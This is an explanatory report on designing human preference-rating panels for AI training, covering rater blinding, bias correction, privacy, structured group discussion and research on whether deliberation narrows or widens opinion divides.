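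Two raters preferred the same draft in the final labels 78.1% of the time, compared with 57% to 71% in the earlier examples of paired comparisons. Commitment before the reveal may have raised agreement, but so may other parts of the study's design. The researchers had kept only pairs in which most of their AI judges agreed on the better draft, which removed many close calls. The software also warned raters about inconsistent answers, such as preferring the only draft they had marked as leaking. And everyone who rated an item could read an AI-written comparison, which might have led them to the same conclusion, right or wrong.

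A developer who copies this design should store both rounds and count the changes. Suppose raters revise 80 of 1,000 judgements, and 70 of the changes favour the draft with the shorter list of details. The comparison might have exposed real leaks, or it might have made long drafts look bad. Checking a sample of those 70 against careful expert labels would help show which happened.

### Hiding which model wrote the response

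Raters may have heard that a certain model is the best, or dislike the company behind it. Hiding the model's name is an easy way to keep such opinions from affecting the ratings, and it is already common. Like the participants in PARETO and Search Arena, PrivacyAlign's raters didn't see model names, only "Assistant A" and "Assistant B".

Blinding can fail if a response mentions its maker or has a style that raters recognise. A developer can remove self-descriptions and, at the end of a session, ask raters to guess which of two models wrote a response. With 100 independent guesses, chance alone would usually give 40 to 60 correct answers. A much higher number would mean many raters could tell the models apart.

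Even perfect blinding leaves biases that come from the text itself. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested how a model learns such biases in training. They signed each response with a first name that suggested a gender and an ethnicity, and simulated 60 raters who tended to favour certain names. They then trained a language model on the raters' comparisons using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The model started out balanced but ended up using the favoured kind of name with a probability of 0.96.

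### What rater identifiers make possible

The method that Ferrara and colleagues propose adds a term for each rater's bias to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + θₖd))

As before, a and b are the rewards. The new term θₖ is how strongly rater k favours some trait, such as length. The value of d is 1 if only A has the trait, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if both or neither do. If two responses are equally good and only A is long, a rater with θ = 0 picks A half the time, and a rater with θ = 1 picks it 73% of the time.

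Training with this correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the favoured names. On MultiPref, which has real raters, it removed about half of the increase in length that ordinary training caused.

To estimate θ for each rater, a developer has to know which ratings came from the same person, and few public datasets include that information. Without it, the method can fit only one bias term for the whole panel. The loss is limited because the model absorbs mainly the lean that raters share, and Ferrara and colleagues report that knowing the raters' identities does not determine how much of that shared lean the method removes.

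Even with identifiers, we can measure each rater's bias only relative to the other raters, so we can't detect a bias they all share. If every rater favours long answers equally, the ratings look exactly as they would if long answers were better. Someone has to decide on other grounds how much length should count.

Identifiers are more useful for comparing raters or camps, if each person rates enough items. The MultiPref data that Ferrara and colleagues used has about 136 judgements per rater. PrivacyAlign limited each person to six items, which spread the work over many people but gave almost no information about any one rater's habits.

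### Accountability and rater privacy

Complete anonymity would make careless work hard to deal with. Tamber and colleagues removed raters who gave poor explanations, along with everything they had submitted, which requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. A developer also can't ask a rater what she meant by a puzzling answer without a way to contact her.

Raters who know that the developer can trace their answers have a reason to please it. PrivacyAlign accepted only people with at least 200 earlier submissions on the platform Prolific and an approval rate of at least 99%. On a simple count, someone with three rejections in exactly 200 submissions would not qualify. HelpSteer2 dropped some raters who often differed from the rest, and a rater who expects this may try to guess what the others will answer.

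Replacing names with codes doesn't remove this pressure if the developer can still reject work or exclude the rater behind a code. The developer may reduce it more by promising to pay for every rating that passes checks unrelated to opinion, such as a minimum time and a few items with obvious answers, and never to reject work for disagreeing with the majority.

Replacing raters' names with codes doesn't make the data anonymous. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a coded record is still personal data for a developer that can link it back to a person. The regulation also gives extra protection to political opinions, which a developer has to collect to balance a panel politically. Two sexes, five age bands, four ethnic groups and two political camps make 80 combinations, so a panel of 300 has fewer than four people per combination on average, and some raters will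 be the only person in their combination. Written reasons can identify people too, for example if a rater mentions her job or her town.

A workable compromise is to divide the information between the recruitment platform and the developer. The platform keeps the names and payment details. The developer gets a random code for each rater and the few characteristics it needs to balance the panel, and deletes the link to the platform once its quality checks are done. For a public release, the developer can issue new codes, merge small groups and check the written reasons for personal details. Outsiders can still look for differences between raters and between the larger groups, though not within the smallest ones.

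## Running a group discussion among raters

Once raters have committed to a first judgement, a developer can let some of them discuss their ratings with one another. Discussion takes much longer than rating and ends the independence that makes a majority vote useful. It is most likely to help when a rater has made a mistake that someone else can demonstrate. Suppose a user in Dublin asks how much notice a tenant must give, and three of four raters prefer a response that describes English law. The fourth can show the others the word "Dublin" in the prompt. Discussion is less likely to help if some raters find a response warm and others find it gushing, because neither side can point to similar evidence.

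### The procedure

A discussion among raters can follow five steps:

1. Each rater judges the items alone and writes a short reason for each rating.
2. The developer picks out the items on which the ratings differ enough to be worth discussing.
3. Software puts three or four of an item's raters into a group, with both sides present.
4. All the reasons appear at once, under pseudonyms, and the group discusses them in a text chat for up to ten minutes.
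5. Each rater privately keeps or changes her rating, or marks the item as impossible to settle.

The rule for choosing which items to discuss determines most of the work. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), five of the researchers rated how much of a given ability or kind of knowledge a test question demands, on a scale from 0 to 5, with three people rating each of 900 items. They met to discuss every item whose highest and lowest ratings were two or more points apart, and settled the rest by majority vote. Ratings of 2, 3 and 3 became a 3 without discussion, whereas an item rated 2, 2 and 4 was discussed. The vote can't tie, because three whole-number ratings within one point of each other always include two that match.

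The same threshold would send slight disagreements to discussion on NVIDIA's scale, which has no zero. Verdicts of −1 and +1 differ by two points, but they are adjacent on the scale and mean only that two raters lean slightly in opposite directions. A developer using that scale could send an item to discussion when at least one rater chose −2 or −3 and at least one other chose +2 or +3. The necklace item described at the start, with verdicts of +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2, would qualify.

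No rule based on disagreement will catch an item that everyone got wrong in the same way. An expert can check a small random sample of the undisputed items to see how common such errors are.

In the earlier example, 300 raters spent a total of 1,000 hours giving four ratings to each of 3,000 items. Having the four raters discuss each item for ten minutes would add 300 hours if done for 15% of the items and 2,000 hours if done for all of them.

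### Reading one counterargument

The cheapest form of discussion is to show a rater a single argument from someone who disagrees. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) tested this in *MicroTalk* with Mechanical Turk workers who had to decide whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a place. Under the task's rules, being born or working somewhere doesn't count, but holding national office does. A sentence about Bush and "his secretary of state" therefore shows that he lived in the United States, but many people miss the connection.

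Workers who only answered the questions were right 59% of the time. Another group also had to explain each answer and then read an opposing argument, taken from the most accurate workers in an earlier run. This group was right 66% of the time before reading the opposing arguments and 71% after, so more than half of the 12-point gain may have come from having to write down a reason. The researchers couldn't rule out that less careful workers had dropped out of the longer task. Still, asking for reasons takes little extra effort, and developers should do it whether or not a discussion follows.

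The larger gain came when the researchers combined the answers. For the same money, their full procedure labelled 84% of the sentences correctly, compared with 64% for the best method of combining independent votes and 58% for a simple majority. Paying for more independent votes barely helped after the third or fourth, because the majority was wrong on many of these sentences.

The researchers chose 20 especially hard sentences, and the correct answer to all 20 was "yes". Some of the improvement in these figures could therefore have come from people becoming more willing to say yes, which would have made them less accurate on a set that also included "no" answers.

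Arguments also persuade people of false things. In an early version of the system, nearly as many workers abandoned a right answer after reading a bad argument as corrected a wrong answer. When the researchers wrote better arguments, workers changed their answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but the share of those changes that led to the right answer was no different.

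To find workers who would resist bad arguments, Drapeau and colleagues kept only those whose own explanations scored as complex on a readability formula. These workers' accuracy rose from 63% to 78% after they read opposing arguments. A developer should hesitate before copying this filter, since it may exclude people who write plainly or in a second language. When a later research team tried it on similar sentences, it shrank the pool of workers considerably and had little effect.

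Researchers on the same project tried showing people arguments for both sides before they answered, and accuracy didn't improve. This was only an early prototype, but the result fits the advice to have raters commit to an answer before reading the other side.

### Talking it through

A written argument can't be adjusted to the reader's responses, so if it addresses a mistake she hasn't made, her actual mistake goes uncorrected. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) paired workers who had given different answers and let them argue in a live chat. Either worker could end the chat by reporting that they had agreed or that they never would.

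On sentences much like those in the earlier study, live argument raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. Reading a single prepared counterargument raised it by 6.8 points in a comparison group of 12. But each live discussion took an average of 225 seconds, much of it spent waiting for the other person to type, compared with 14 seconds for reading and reacting to a counterargument.

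The study's most striking result comes from a word puzzle, in which players' accuracy rose from 66.7% before discussion to 98.8% afterwards. Players see candidate words, clues to match and clues to avoid. In a simple example, the candidates are "business", "card" and "knot", with "suit" and "tie" as the clues to match and "corporation" and "speed" as the clues to avoid. The answer is "card", because "business" is close to "corporation" and a "knot" is a unit of speed.

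Only 12 people took part, on seven puzzles, and no comparison group tried the puzzles again without discussing them. Players could discuss the same puzzle with several partners in turn, so one person's correct solution could spread through the whole group. The researchers had also tested each puzzle on experts to confirm that it had a single best answer. The result illustrates what discussion can do at its best, when there is a right answer that is easy to recognise once somebody explains it, but few pairs of chat responses have such an answer.

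Carro's participants, described in the section on briefings, gained nothing from discussion once they had read a debate. The difference is probably that they had less to check their arguments against than the workers in Chen and colleagues' sentence task. Chen's workers had five rules, each with a short name, and used those names in 70% of their discussions. Carro's participants were discussing obscure technology and had only the debate itself to go on. Raters need something to base their arguments on, such as guidelines with numbered or named rules and the sources a response cites.

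Raters may also need practice. Before the discussions, workers had to choose the best of several justifications for an answer, and the software explained why the weaker ones failed, for example because they relied on facts that weren't in the sentence. The researchers added this step after pilot discussions in which many workers argued without understanding the instructions.

Workers who changed their minds in the sentence task mostly did so because an argument convinced them (79%), but in 18% of cases they had learned something about the rules. That learning may have carried over to later items, since workers who had discussed scored higher on new sentences than those who had not (73.9% compared with 66.7%), but the difference could be chance.

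### Factual items and matters of judgement

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) compared discussion of a factual question with discussion of a subjective one. In the factual task, called the relation task, people judged whether a sentence says that someone lived or died in a place. In the subjective task, they judged whether each of 40 short Amazon reviews was sarcastic. An earlier group of raters had split three to two on these reviews.

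The 316 participants worked through four stages that began an hour apart. They first labelled ten texts alone. Software then gave everyone a pseudonym and formed groups of three in which one person had labelled the text under discussion differently from the other two. Each group discussed the text in two rounds of text chat. At the end of the second round, each person chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable" as their final answer, and nobody saw the others' answers until everyone had submitted.

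If disagreement leads to extra work, raters have a reason to guess the popular answer in the first round. The researchers therefore gave raters with few disputed texts ordinary labelling tasks to fill the time, so nobody could finish early by agreeing.

| | Relation task | Sarcasm task |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement before discussion, from 0 (none) to 1 (an even split) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Expected disagreement because of missing context | 49% | 4% |
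| Expected disagreement because of contradictory evidence | 18% | 43% |
| Blamed a fuzzy definition after discussion | 28% | 43% |
| Accuracy at predicting whether a text would divide people (50% is chance) | 61% | No better than chance |
| Effect of discussion on correctness | Improved | Not measured |

The disagreement scores correspond roughly to an 85 to 15 split on a typical relation text and a 72 to 28 split on a typical sarcasm text.

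On the relation task, people who discussed their answers gave better ones afterward. Two small comparison groups did not improve. In one, 24 people looked at the texts again without new information, and in the other, 26 people saw how their group had split but couldn't talk. This is the study's best evidence that exchanging reasons matters and that merely learning you are outnumbered does not help.

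The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the researchers left "irresolvable" answers out of the calculation. Suppose a rater gets 15 of 25 texts right, or 60%, and then marks five hard ones as irresolvable, including one she had right. Her score rises to 14 out of 20, or 70%, although she hasn't corrected any answers.

For the sarcasm task, the study can show only whether people came to agree. Groups did not settle factual disputes more often than disputes about sarcasm. The estimate was slightly higher for sarcasm, but the difference could be chance. Discussion can evidently lead people to a shared answer even when the question has no clear one.

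People's own views of why they disagreed were a better guide to whether they would settle. Other things being equal, the odds of settling in a group whose members all called the text subjective were about 0.12 times those in a group where nobody did. A vague definition and contradictory evidence also made settlement less likely. Participants gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a text subjective because they had failed to agree about it. A developer could also ask for the suspected cause of disagreement in the first round, and prioritize "I think someone missed a detail" for discussion over "this is a matter of taste".

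### Agreement gained and accuracy gained

Discussion almost always makes raters agree more, but it doesn't necessarily make the panel's labels more accurate. Suppose three raters split two against one on 100 items, and the majority is right on 60 of them. They discuss every item, and the dissenter always gives way. Average agreement between pairs of raters rises from 33% to 100%, and the average rater's accuracy rises from 53% to 60%. But the panel's majority label is still right on only 60 items.

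Now suppose the dissenter is right about the other 40 items and persuades the majority on 25 of them, but also talks it out of the right answer on 5 of the 60 it had judged correctly. The panel again agrees on every item, but this time it is right on 80. Telling the two panels apart requires items with verified answers, and the most useful numbers are how many judgements changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

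The gains of 16.7 points and from 66.7% to 98.8% are averages over individual workers, so in principle some of the improvement could be of the empty sort. Chen and colleagues also combined the workers' answers to the relation questions, and the resulting labels were more accurate than those that one-shot counterarguments produced at any budget they simulated.

Schaekermann and colleagues tested for groupthink by counting how often a majority of two prevailed. It did so about half the time, which they take as evidence that their design discouraged people from following the majority. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the other half includes texts the group never settled as well as those on which the dissenter won, and because the groups that sided with the majority could have done so as easily from pressure as from conviction.

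The experts in Zhou's group agreed fairly well before they met, averaging 0.83 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good. The ratings they then settled on together agreed with GPT-4o's at 0.86. This doesn't show that the meeting made the ratings more accurate, because the first figure measures agreement among the experts and the second measures agreement between their joint ratings and a model's.

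The meeting revealed more about why the raters had disagreed. Some had misread terms in a language they don't use every day, and some lacked the knowledge to judge very hard questions. A few couldn't explain their own ratings, and Zhou and colleagues suggested they might have been tired. Others had rated differently because of their cultural background. A developer would want discussion to correct misreadings and guesses made when tired, but a panel recruited for its diversity should keep the cultural differences. The raters were co-authors judging the difficulty of test questions, so strangers judging chat responses might be less frank about their mistakes.

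Medicine has used this kind of adjudication for longer. In a study of grader variability in diabetic eye disease, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018) had retina specialists grade photographs separately and then discuss their differences until they agreed. Retinal images suit discussion because a doctor who has spotted a tiny bleed can show it to the others. The researchers used the agreed grade as the standard for judging individual doctors and an algorithm. This is reasonable when nothing better exists, but it meant they couldn't test whether the agreed grades were correct.

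### Group size and speaking order

A dispute over one pair of responses needs a smaller group than a deliberative poll. In a ten-minute discussion, three raters can each speak for more than three minutes, while ten raters get only one minute each. The crowd experiments used groups of two or three. Because some participants dropped out, Schaekermann and colleagues could compare the two sizes, and they found that pairs who disagreed settled more disputes than groups of three split two against one.

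In a pair, there is also no united majority for a dissenter to face, unlike in Asch's experiments. If enough raters disagree, a group of four with two on each side gives everyone an ally, but none of the crowd studies tried this.

They didn't vary who spoke first either. In a written discussion, showing all the reasons at once removes the first speaker's advantage. In a spoken one, the moderator can begin with the person whose rating is furthest from the others' and rotate the order from item to item.

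### Dominance

In Schaekermann's study, groups whose members wrote similar amounts were less likely to settle a dispute, and less likely to be right when they did settle one. The researchers found this surprising, and it casts some doubt on the intuitive advice that a moderator should stop one person from doing all the talking.

Perhaps one member often knew the relevant rule and explained it, leaving the others little to add. Or perhaps harder texts made everyone write more, so difficulty led to both the equal contributions and the errors. The data can't separate these explanations. Either way, a moderator probably shouldn't aim for equal word counts. She should make sure that everyone has a chance to speak and that someone responds to every reason given.

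In the same study, when group members thought a text needed more expertise than they had, any agreement they reached was more likely to be wrong. When they thought the text lacked context, their agreement was more likely to be right, perhaps because the guidelines told them not to fill in missing facts and someone remembered this. A group that says it lacks the expertise to judge an item should be able to pass it to a specialist without voting.

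### Pressure to agree

Some pressure comes from the rules of the discussion. According to research that Schaekermann and colleagues review, jurors who must reach a unanimous verdict have more conflict, change their minds more and end up more confident. Time limits tend to reduce the number of arguments people make and polarise the discussion. Rater panels need some time limit, but a developer can make it generous, let groups finish early and never require a joint answer.

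Payment can undo these precautions. In the same study, the researchers promised a 50-cent bonus for each disputed text on which the whole group chose the correct answer, which could be "irresolvable". They meant to reward care, but a dissenter who was right could earn the bonus only by persuading the others, and had no financial reason to hold out if she couldn't. In the end, the researchers paid the bonus to every group that reached consensus on one of the two labels. It is safer to pay raters for their time and for giving a reason, whatever the outcome.

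Raters also feel pressure from how others sound. A written chat hides tone of voice and accent, and pseudonyms hide seniority. But text gives fast typists an advantage, and participants complained about partners who replied with a single word.

Dropout is a more ordinary problem. Only 78% of the participants completed all four stages, and the researchers excluded 110 of 418 groups because too few members remained or the only dissenter had left. Starting a discussion while an item's raters are still online would lose fewer people than asking them to come back in an hour.

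### Moderators, human and automated

A moderator is neutral if she has no stake in which rating wins. She shouldn't rate the items herself, and it helps if she doesn't know which model wrote which response or what label the developer expects. An employee of the developer can do the job, but raters may watch her for hints about the right answer.

The moderator's main task is to connect opinions to evidence. If a rater calls a response misleading, the moderator asks which sentence is misleading and which guideline it breaks. She restates the minority's reason just before the private vote so that raters have it fresh in mind. When a discussion exposes a gap in the guidelines, she should record it for the developer instead of making up a rule. Otherwise each group will invent its own rule, and ratings from different groups will no longer be comparable.

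Software can do much of the routine work. Stanford's platform manages the speaking queue and keeps time, and simple software can also form groups, post the first-round reasons and remind members who haven't commented. A panel can sensibly automate the timekeeping and assign a human moderator to the few items where the stakes are high or the discussion is heated.

Language models could take on more of the discussion. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help groups find common ground. A model drafts a group statement from the members' opinions, the members rate it, and the model revises it in response. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that in evaluations with more than 5,700 participants, people often preferred the AI-written statements to those of human mediators.

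*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that this shows only that a model can find wording that people rank highly. On this view, deliberation succeeds if it improves people's understanding, which satisfaction with the final text measures poorly. The objection is stronger for raters, because a statement that both responses have strengths may please the whole group but be useless as a label. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* itself cites critics who fear that aiming for agreement reduces deliberation to a product.

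A mediator of this kind could still usefully summarise each side's reasons, with the raters on that side then approving or correcting the summary. The final judgements would remain private. It would be a mistake to use a model in place of a missing dissenter, because simulated participants tend to drift back towards the model's baseline views as a discussion goes on, as *The Deliberative Deficit* notes.

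### Guided self-reflection

A language model can also replace the group. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that asks a rater Socratic questions about her label. It asks for her evidence, tests where she draws the line between categories and lets her revise the label. She can do this at any time because she doesn't have to wait for a partner.

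The researchers reused the relation and sarcasm tasks and compared their results with data published by Schaekermann's team. Relation labels were 64.79% accurate after the dialogue, compared with 48.86% after the earlier group discussions. They found no difference on the sarcasm task. 28% of participants became more confident in their labels, whereas confidence hadn't changed in the earlier study.

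The 16-point gap may not be due to the chatbot, because the two studies were conducted years apart with different workers. The older figure is also about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question, perhaps because only disputed texts reached a discussion. A fair test would randomly assign raters to the chatbot, a live group or a simple second look. Greater confidence is good only if raters are right, and the Zurich students became more confident without becoming much more accurate.

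*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, uses better controls. Across two experiments with 5,000 people, it compares Socratic dialogue with alternatives such as reflective writing and having an AI correct one's grammar. The paper reports that the dialogue moderated extreme positions on one gun policy. But the participants were giving opinions on policy, not rating anything, and moderating a rating doesn't necessarily improve it. If a response is dangerous, moving its rating from "much worse" to "slightly worse" makes the rating less accurate.

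Having a chatbot question raters keeps them independent of one another but exposes them all to the same model. If the chatbot questions one kind of answer harder, the whole panel will shift together and agreement will rise. Questions are safer than suggestions because people readily adopt labels that a model proposes, which would be a serious fault in a panel meant to evaluate models. Raters also can't learn through guided reflection what someone from the other camp would have noticed, unless the developer gives the chatbot real reasons from other raters.

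### Labels that are hard to use in company

Some labels amount to an accusation, so a rater who privately thinks that a sentence insults disabled people may hesitate to call it ableist when two others have just described it as harmless. Social pressure can also keep a rater who sees no insult from saying so while sitting beside a disabled person.

In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) had annotators first judge alone whether sentences were hostile to autistic people, using several methods, such as scoring each sentence and comparing sentences with one another. The annotators later met and relabelled sentences together using versions of the same methods. A developer who keeps both sets of labels can see whether people use a particular label less often in a group.

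If raters call 30% of sentences ableist when alone and 20% when together, the discussion may have persuaded them that some sentences weren't ableist, or they may have been reluctant to say what they thought. A private round afterwards helps to separate the two explanations. If the figure goes back up to 28%, most of the drop was due to reluctance, and the group's labels understate how many sentences raters consider ableist. If it stays at 20%, they have probably changed their minds, and the developer needs verified examples to find out whether they were right to.

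## Whether discussion narrows or widens divisions

Research on group discussion suggests that it could either widen or narrow divisions in a rater panel. People who talk with like-minded people often become more extreme, while supporters of rival parties often move closer together in deliberative polls. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff et al., 2026) cites a review of eighty papers that split roughly evenly between the two results. Much of the difference probably comes from who is in the group and how the discussion works, both of which a developer controls.

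### Four ways the ratings can move

In the gun control example, 80% of one camp and 40% of the other approved of Response A, giving it scores of 0.8 and 0.4. Suppose the two camps are equally large, and everyone discusses the response and rates it again. The table shows four possible results. The last three columns give the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree about whether to approve of the response.

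| After discussion | Camp 1 | Camp 2 | Gap | Agreement within camps | Agreement between camps | Agreement overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| Convergence | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 54% | 50% | 52% |
| Polarisation | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 70% | 34% | 52% |
| Common shift | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 66% | 50% | 58% |

Overall agreement is the same whether the camps converge, polarise or stay put. It depends only on the share of the whole panel that approves, which is 60% in all three cases (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). When the camps polarise, raters agree more with their own side and less with the other, and the two changes cancel out. Overall agreement rises only in the common shift, where approval rises in both camps and the gap between them stays at 0.4.

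To measure a discussion's effect, a developer therefore needs each camp's score before and after it. Even those scores miss changes that cancel out. Suppose 80 people in a camp of 100 approve of a response before the discussion. If ten of them turn against it and ten of the other 20 start to approve of it, a fifth of the camp has changed its mind, but the score is still 0.8.

### Group polarisation

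The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans.

One reason discussion can make a like-minded panel more extreme is that its members share their arguments. Suppose everyone on a panel leans towards gun rights, and together they know ten arguments for their side and two against. Each arrives knowing three for and one against. After an hour of honest and reasonable discussion, each may have heard all twelve, so the ratio of arguments she knows for and against has gone from 3:1 to 5:1.

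The other explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves as holding the group's view at least as firmly as the other members do. A member who thought she was unusually committed finds that the others are just as committed, and adopts a slightly more extreme position.

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied such shifts in *Deliberating About Dollars*. About 3,000 people eligible for jury service considered personal injury cases. They first judged alone how severely to punish the defendant, then joined six-person mock juries that had to reach a unanimous verdict. On a bounded scale of severity, juries moved further in the direction their members already leaned, whether harsh or lenient. Dollar awards mostly went up. In 27% of the juries, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand.

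The researchers suspected that people who argue for a bigger award have a rhetorical advantage over those who argue for a smaller one. Discussions of model outputs might have a similar imbalance, since it is easier to point out a fault in a response than to show that it has none. A scale from 1 to 5 keeps scores from escalating as the dollar awards did, but a panel could still drift towards harsher scores.

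These jurors had not been sorted by politics, so a group can polarise just because its members lean the same way on the case in front of them, even if their politics differ.

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie recruited about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and screened them so that their politics matched their city's. In small groups, each drawn from one city, participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to agree on a position. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups mostly more conservative, so the two cities' participants ended up further apart, although differences within the groups shrank.

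Participants recorded their views anonymously before and after the discussion, and those answers showed the shift too. This fits the conformity experiments, and it means a developer can't rely on confidential second-round ratings to undo the effects of a one-sided discussion.

### America in One Room

The best-known evidence on the other side is America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll reported in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). The survey organisation NORC recruited 526 registered voters from a nationally representative panel, and all but three stayed to the end. Another 844 people answered the surveys without taking part.

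The participants spent a long weekend in the Dallas area discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Moderated groups of about 13 stayed together throughout and alternated between 90-minute discussions and sessions with opposing experts. Groups could send questions to neutral fact-checkers. Before and after the weekend, everyone rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

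The researchers counted 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of one party had chosen 0 and at least 15% of the other had chosen 10, and most other members of each party who had a view leaned the same way as those in their party who chose the extreme score. The table gives average scores for six of these proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
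|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Fund aid to Central America | 7.45 → 7.19 | 3.77 → 4.73 | 3.68 → 2.46 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.21 | 7.0 → 6.47 | 3.07 → 3.26 |

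The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as significant. The 19 include the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which Republicans went from opposing to supporting, although the narrowing between the parties on it could be chance. The average gap across all 26 proposals fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0, while the control group barely changed.

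Most of this substantial narrowing came from both parties shifting in the same direction, with one moving further, or from one party moving while the other stayed where it was. The two parties' averages moved in the same direction on 19 of the 26 proposals, although often one of them hardly moved. There was no proposal on which both parties moved towards each other by a statistically significant amount. Republicans became much more favourable to refugees, for example, while Democrats, who already favoured them, became slightly more so. Democrats turned against the savings bond in large numbers, and Republicans came to like it even less.

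Both parties may have shifted in the same direction because they learned the same facts. But every group shared the same programme, so a lean in the briefing, the experts or the moderation could also explain the shift. A simple partisan lean seems unlikely, because participants moved left on immigration and right on economic policy. More than 90% also strongly rejected the suggestion that their moderator had tried to influence them. But a lean that varied by topic would be hard to rule out from the survey results.

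People who started at 0 or 10 moved closer together on all 26 proposals. Some of this was bound to happen, because someone who answers 10 can only stay there or come down, but all 26 changes remained significant after comparison with the control group, which accounts for this. Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, a later article on the project, describes all 26 proposals as significantly depolarised. For party members as a whole, the journal article supports that claim for only 19 or 20 proposals, depending on whether changes are compared with the control group's.

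The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals, where they had been less sharply opposed. Discussion narrowed divisions mainly where people started far apart, as Fishkin and colleagues had expected. Their theory was that strong partisans have rarely had to take the other side's arguments seriously.

Participants also came to like each other's parties more. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings did not change. These gains are far larger than the 0.21 points out of 10 that Wali and Tayyab used as their human benchmark for the same event, so the two papers presumably measured hostility differently. Participants who had most often given extreme answers warmed to the other party the most.

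### Why the results differ

| | Groups | Moderator and balanced materials | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock juries | Not sorted by politics | No | Unanimous verdict | More extreme verdicts |
| Colorado | Like-minded | No | Group position, then anonymous answers | Cities moved apart |
| America in One Room | Mixed | Yes | Confidential survey | Parties mostly moved closer |

The America in One Room organisers designed the event to counter both of Sunstein's mechanisms. Mixed groups and balanced materials widened the pool of arguments, and moderators raised any points from the briefing that nobody had mentioned. Members did not vote by show of hands, so they had less reason to compare themselves with the group.

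Fishkin and colleagues add an explanation from the psychology of motivated reasoning. People sometimes reason to defend a position and sometimes to get the right answer, and they are more likely to aim for accuracy when they expect to have to justify themselves. The poll has people discuss their reasons aloud, so they still expect to justify themselves even though they record their conclusions in private.

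But the Colorado groups lacked almost all the conditions that America in One Room provided, so comparing the two doesn't show which condition made the difference. Finding out would take an experiment that varies one condition and holds the others constant.

Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) varied group composition in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* They surveyed people in Finland about immigration and assigned about 200 of them either to groups that shared their view or to mixed groups. All the groups had a facilitator, rules for discussion and background information. The like-minded groups did not become more extreme overall, and opponents of immigration became more permissive even when they talked only with one another.

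So a like-minded group doesn't have to polarise if the discussion is well run. The experiment can't show whether the facilitator, the rules or the information was responsible, because every group had all three. It also covered only one issue in one country, and the facts supplied may have favoured a more permissive view.

*The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) reports an experiment in which participants exchanged estimates without discussion. Democrats and Republicans answered factual questions, such as ones about economic or social statistics, on which the parties tend to give different estimates. They then saw estimates from other members of their own party and could revise their answers. Both parties' estimates became more accurate and moved closer together, although nobody had seen an estimate from the other party.

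This is possible because both parties were estimating the same number. If the true figure is 10 and Democrats average 7 while Republicans average 14, moving both averages towards 10 also brings them closer together. As explained earlier, influence helps a group when the people who are furthest off move most, and that applies here too. Without a true figure, the two groups have nothing to converge on, so the result should apply better to items about a response's accuracy than to items about its fairness.

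Estimates alone also convey no arguments or tone of voice, so the participants had little chance to win approval by sounding more loyal than their neighbours. A developer could do the same by showing raters a summary of the first-round scores on a factual item, though this kind of feedback did little to improve the accuracy of the students in Zurich.

### Opinion mixing in three online polls

Goyal and colleagues argue that polarisation is too narrow a measure of what discussion does. They also want to know whether people's views shift relative to one another. If everyone in a group moves halfway towards the average, the spread shrinks, but their order from most to least enthusiastic stays the same. If some supporters develop doubts while some sceptics become more favourable, the spread may not change.

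Their measure is a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of participants:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs that swapped) / all pairs

If Ana supports a proposal more than Ben both before and after, the pair has kept its order. A tau of 1 means that no pairs swapped order, and a tau of 0 means that half did. The researchers describe a lower tau as more "opinion mixing".

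They applied it to two online polls that Meta ran with Stanford, the 2022 poll on behaviour in virtual-reality spaces and the 2023 forum on chatbots. Both had control groups that answered the same surveys twice, without the briefing or the discussions.

| | 2022 poll | 2022 controls | 2023 poll | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who completed both surveys | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
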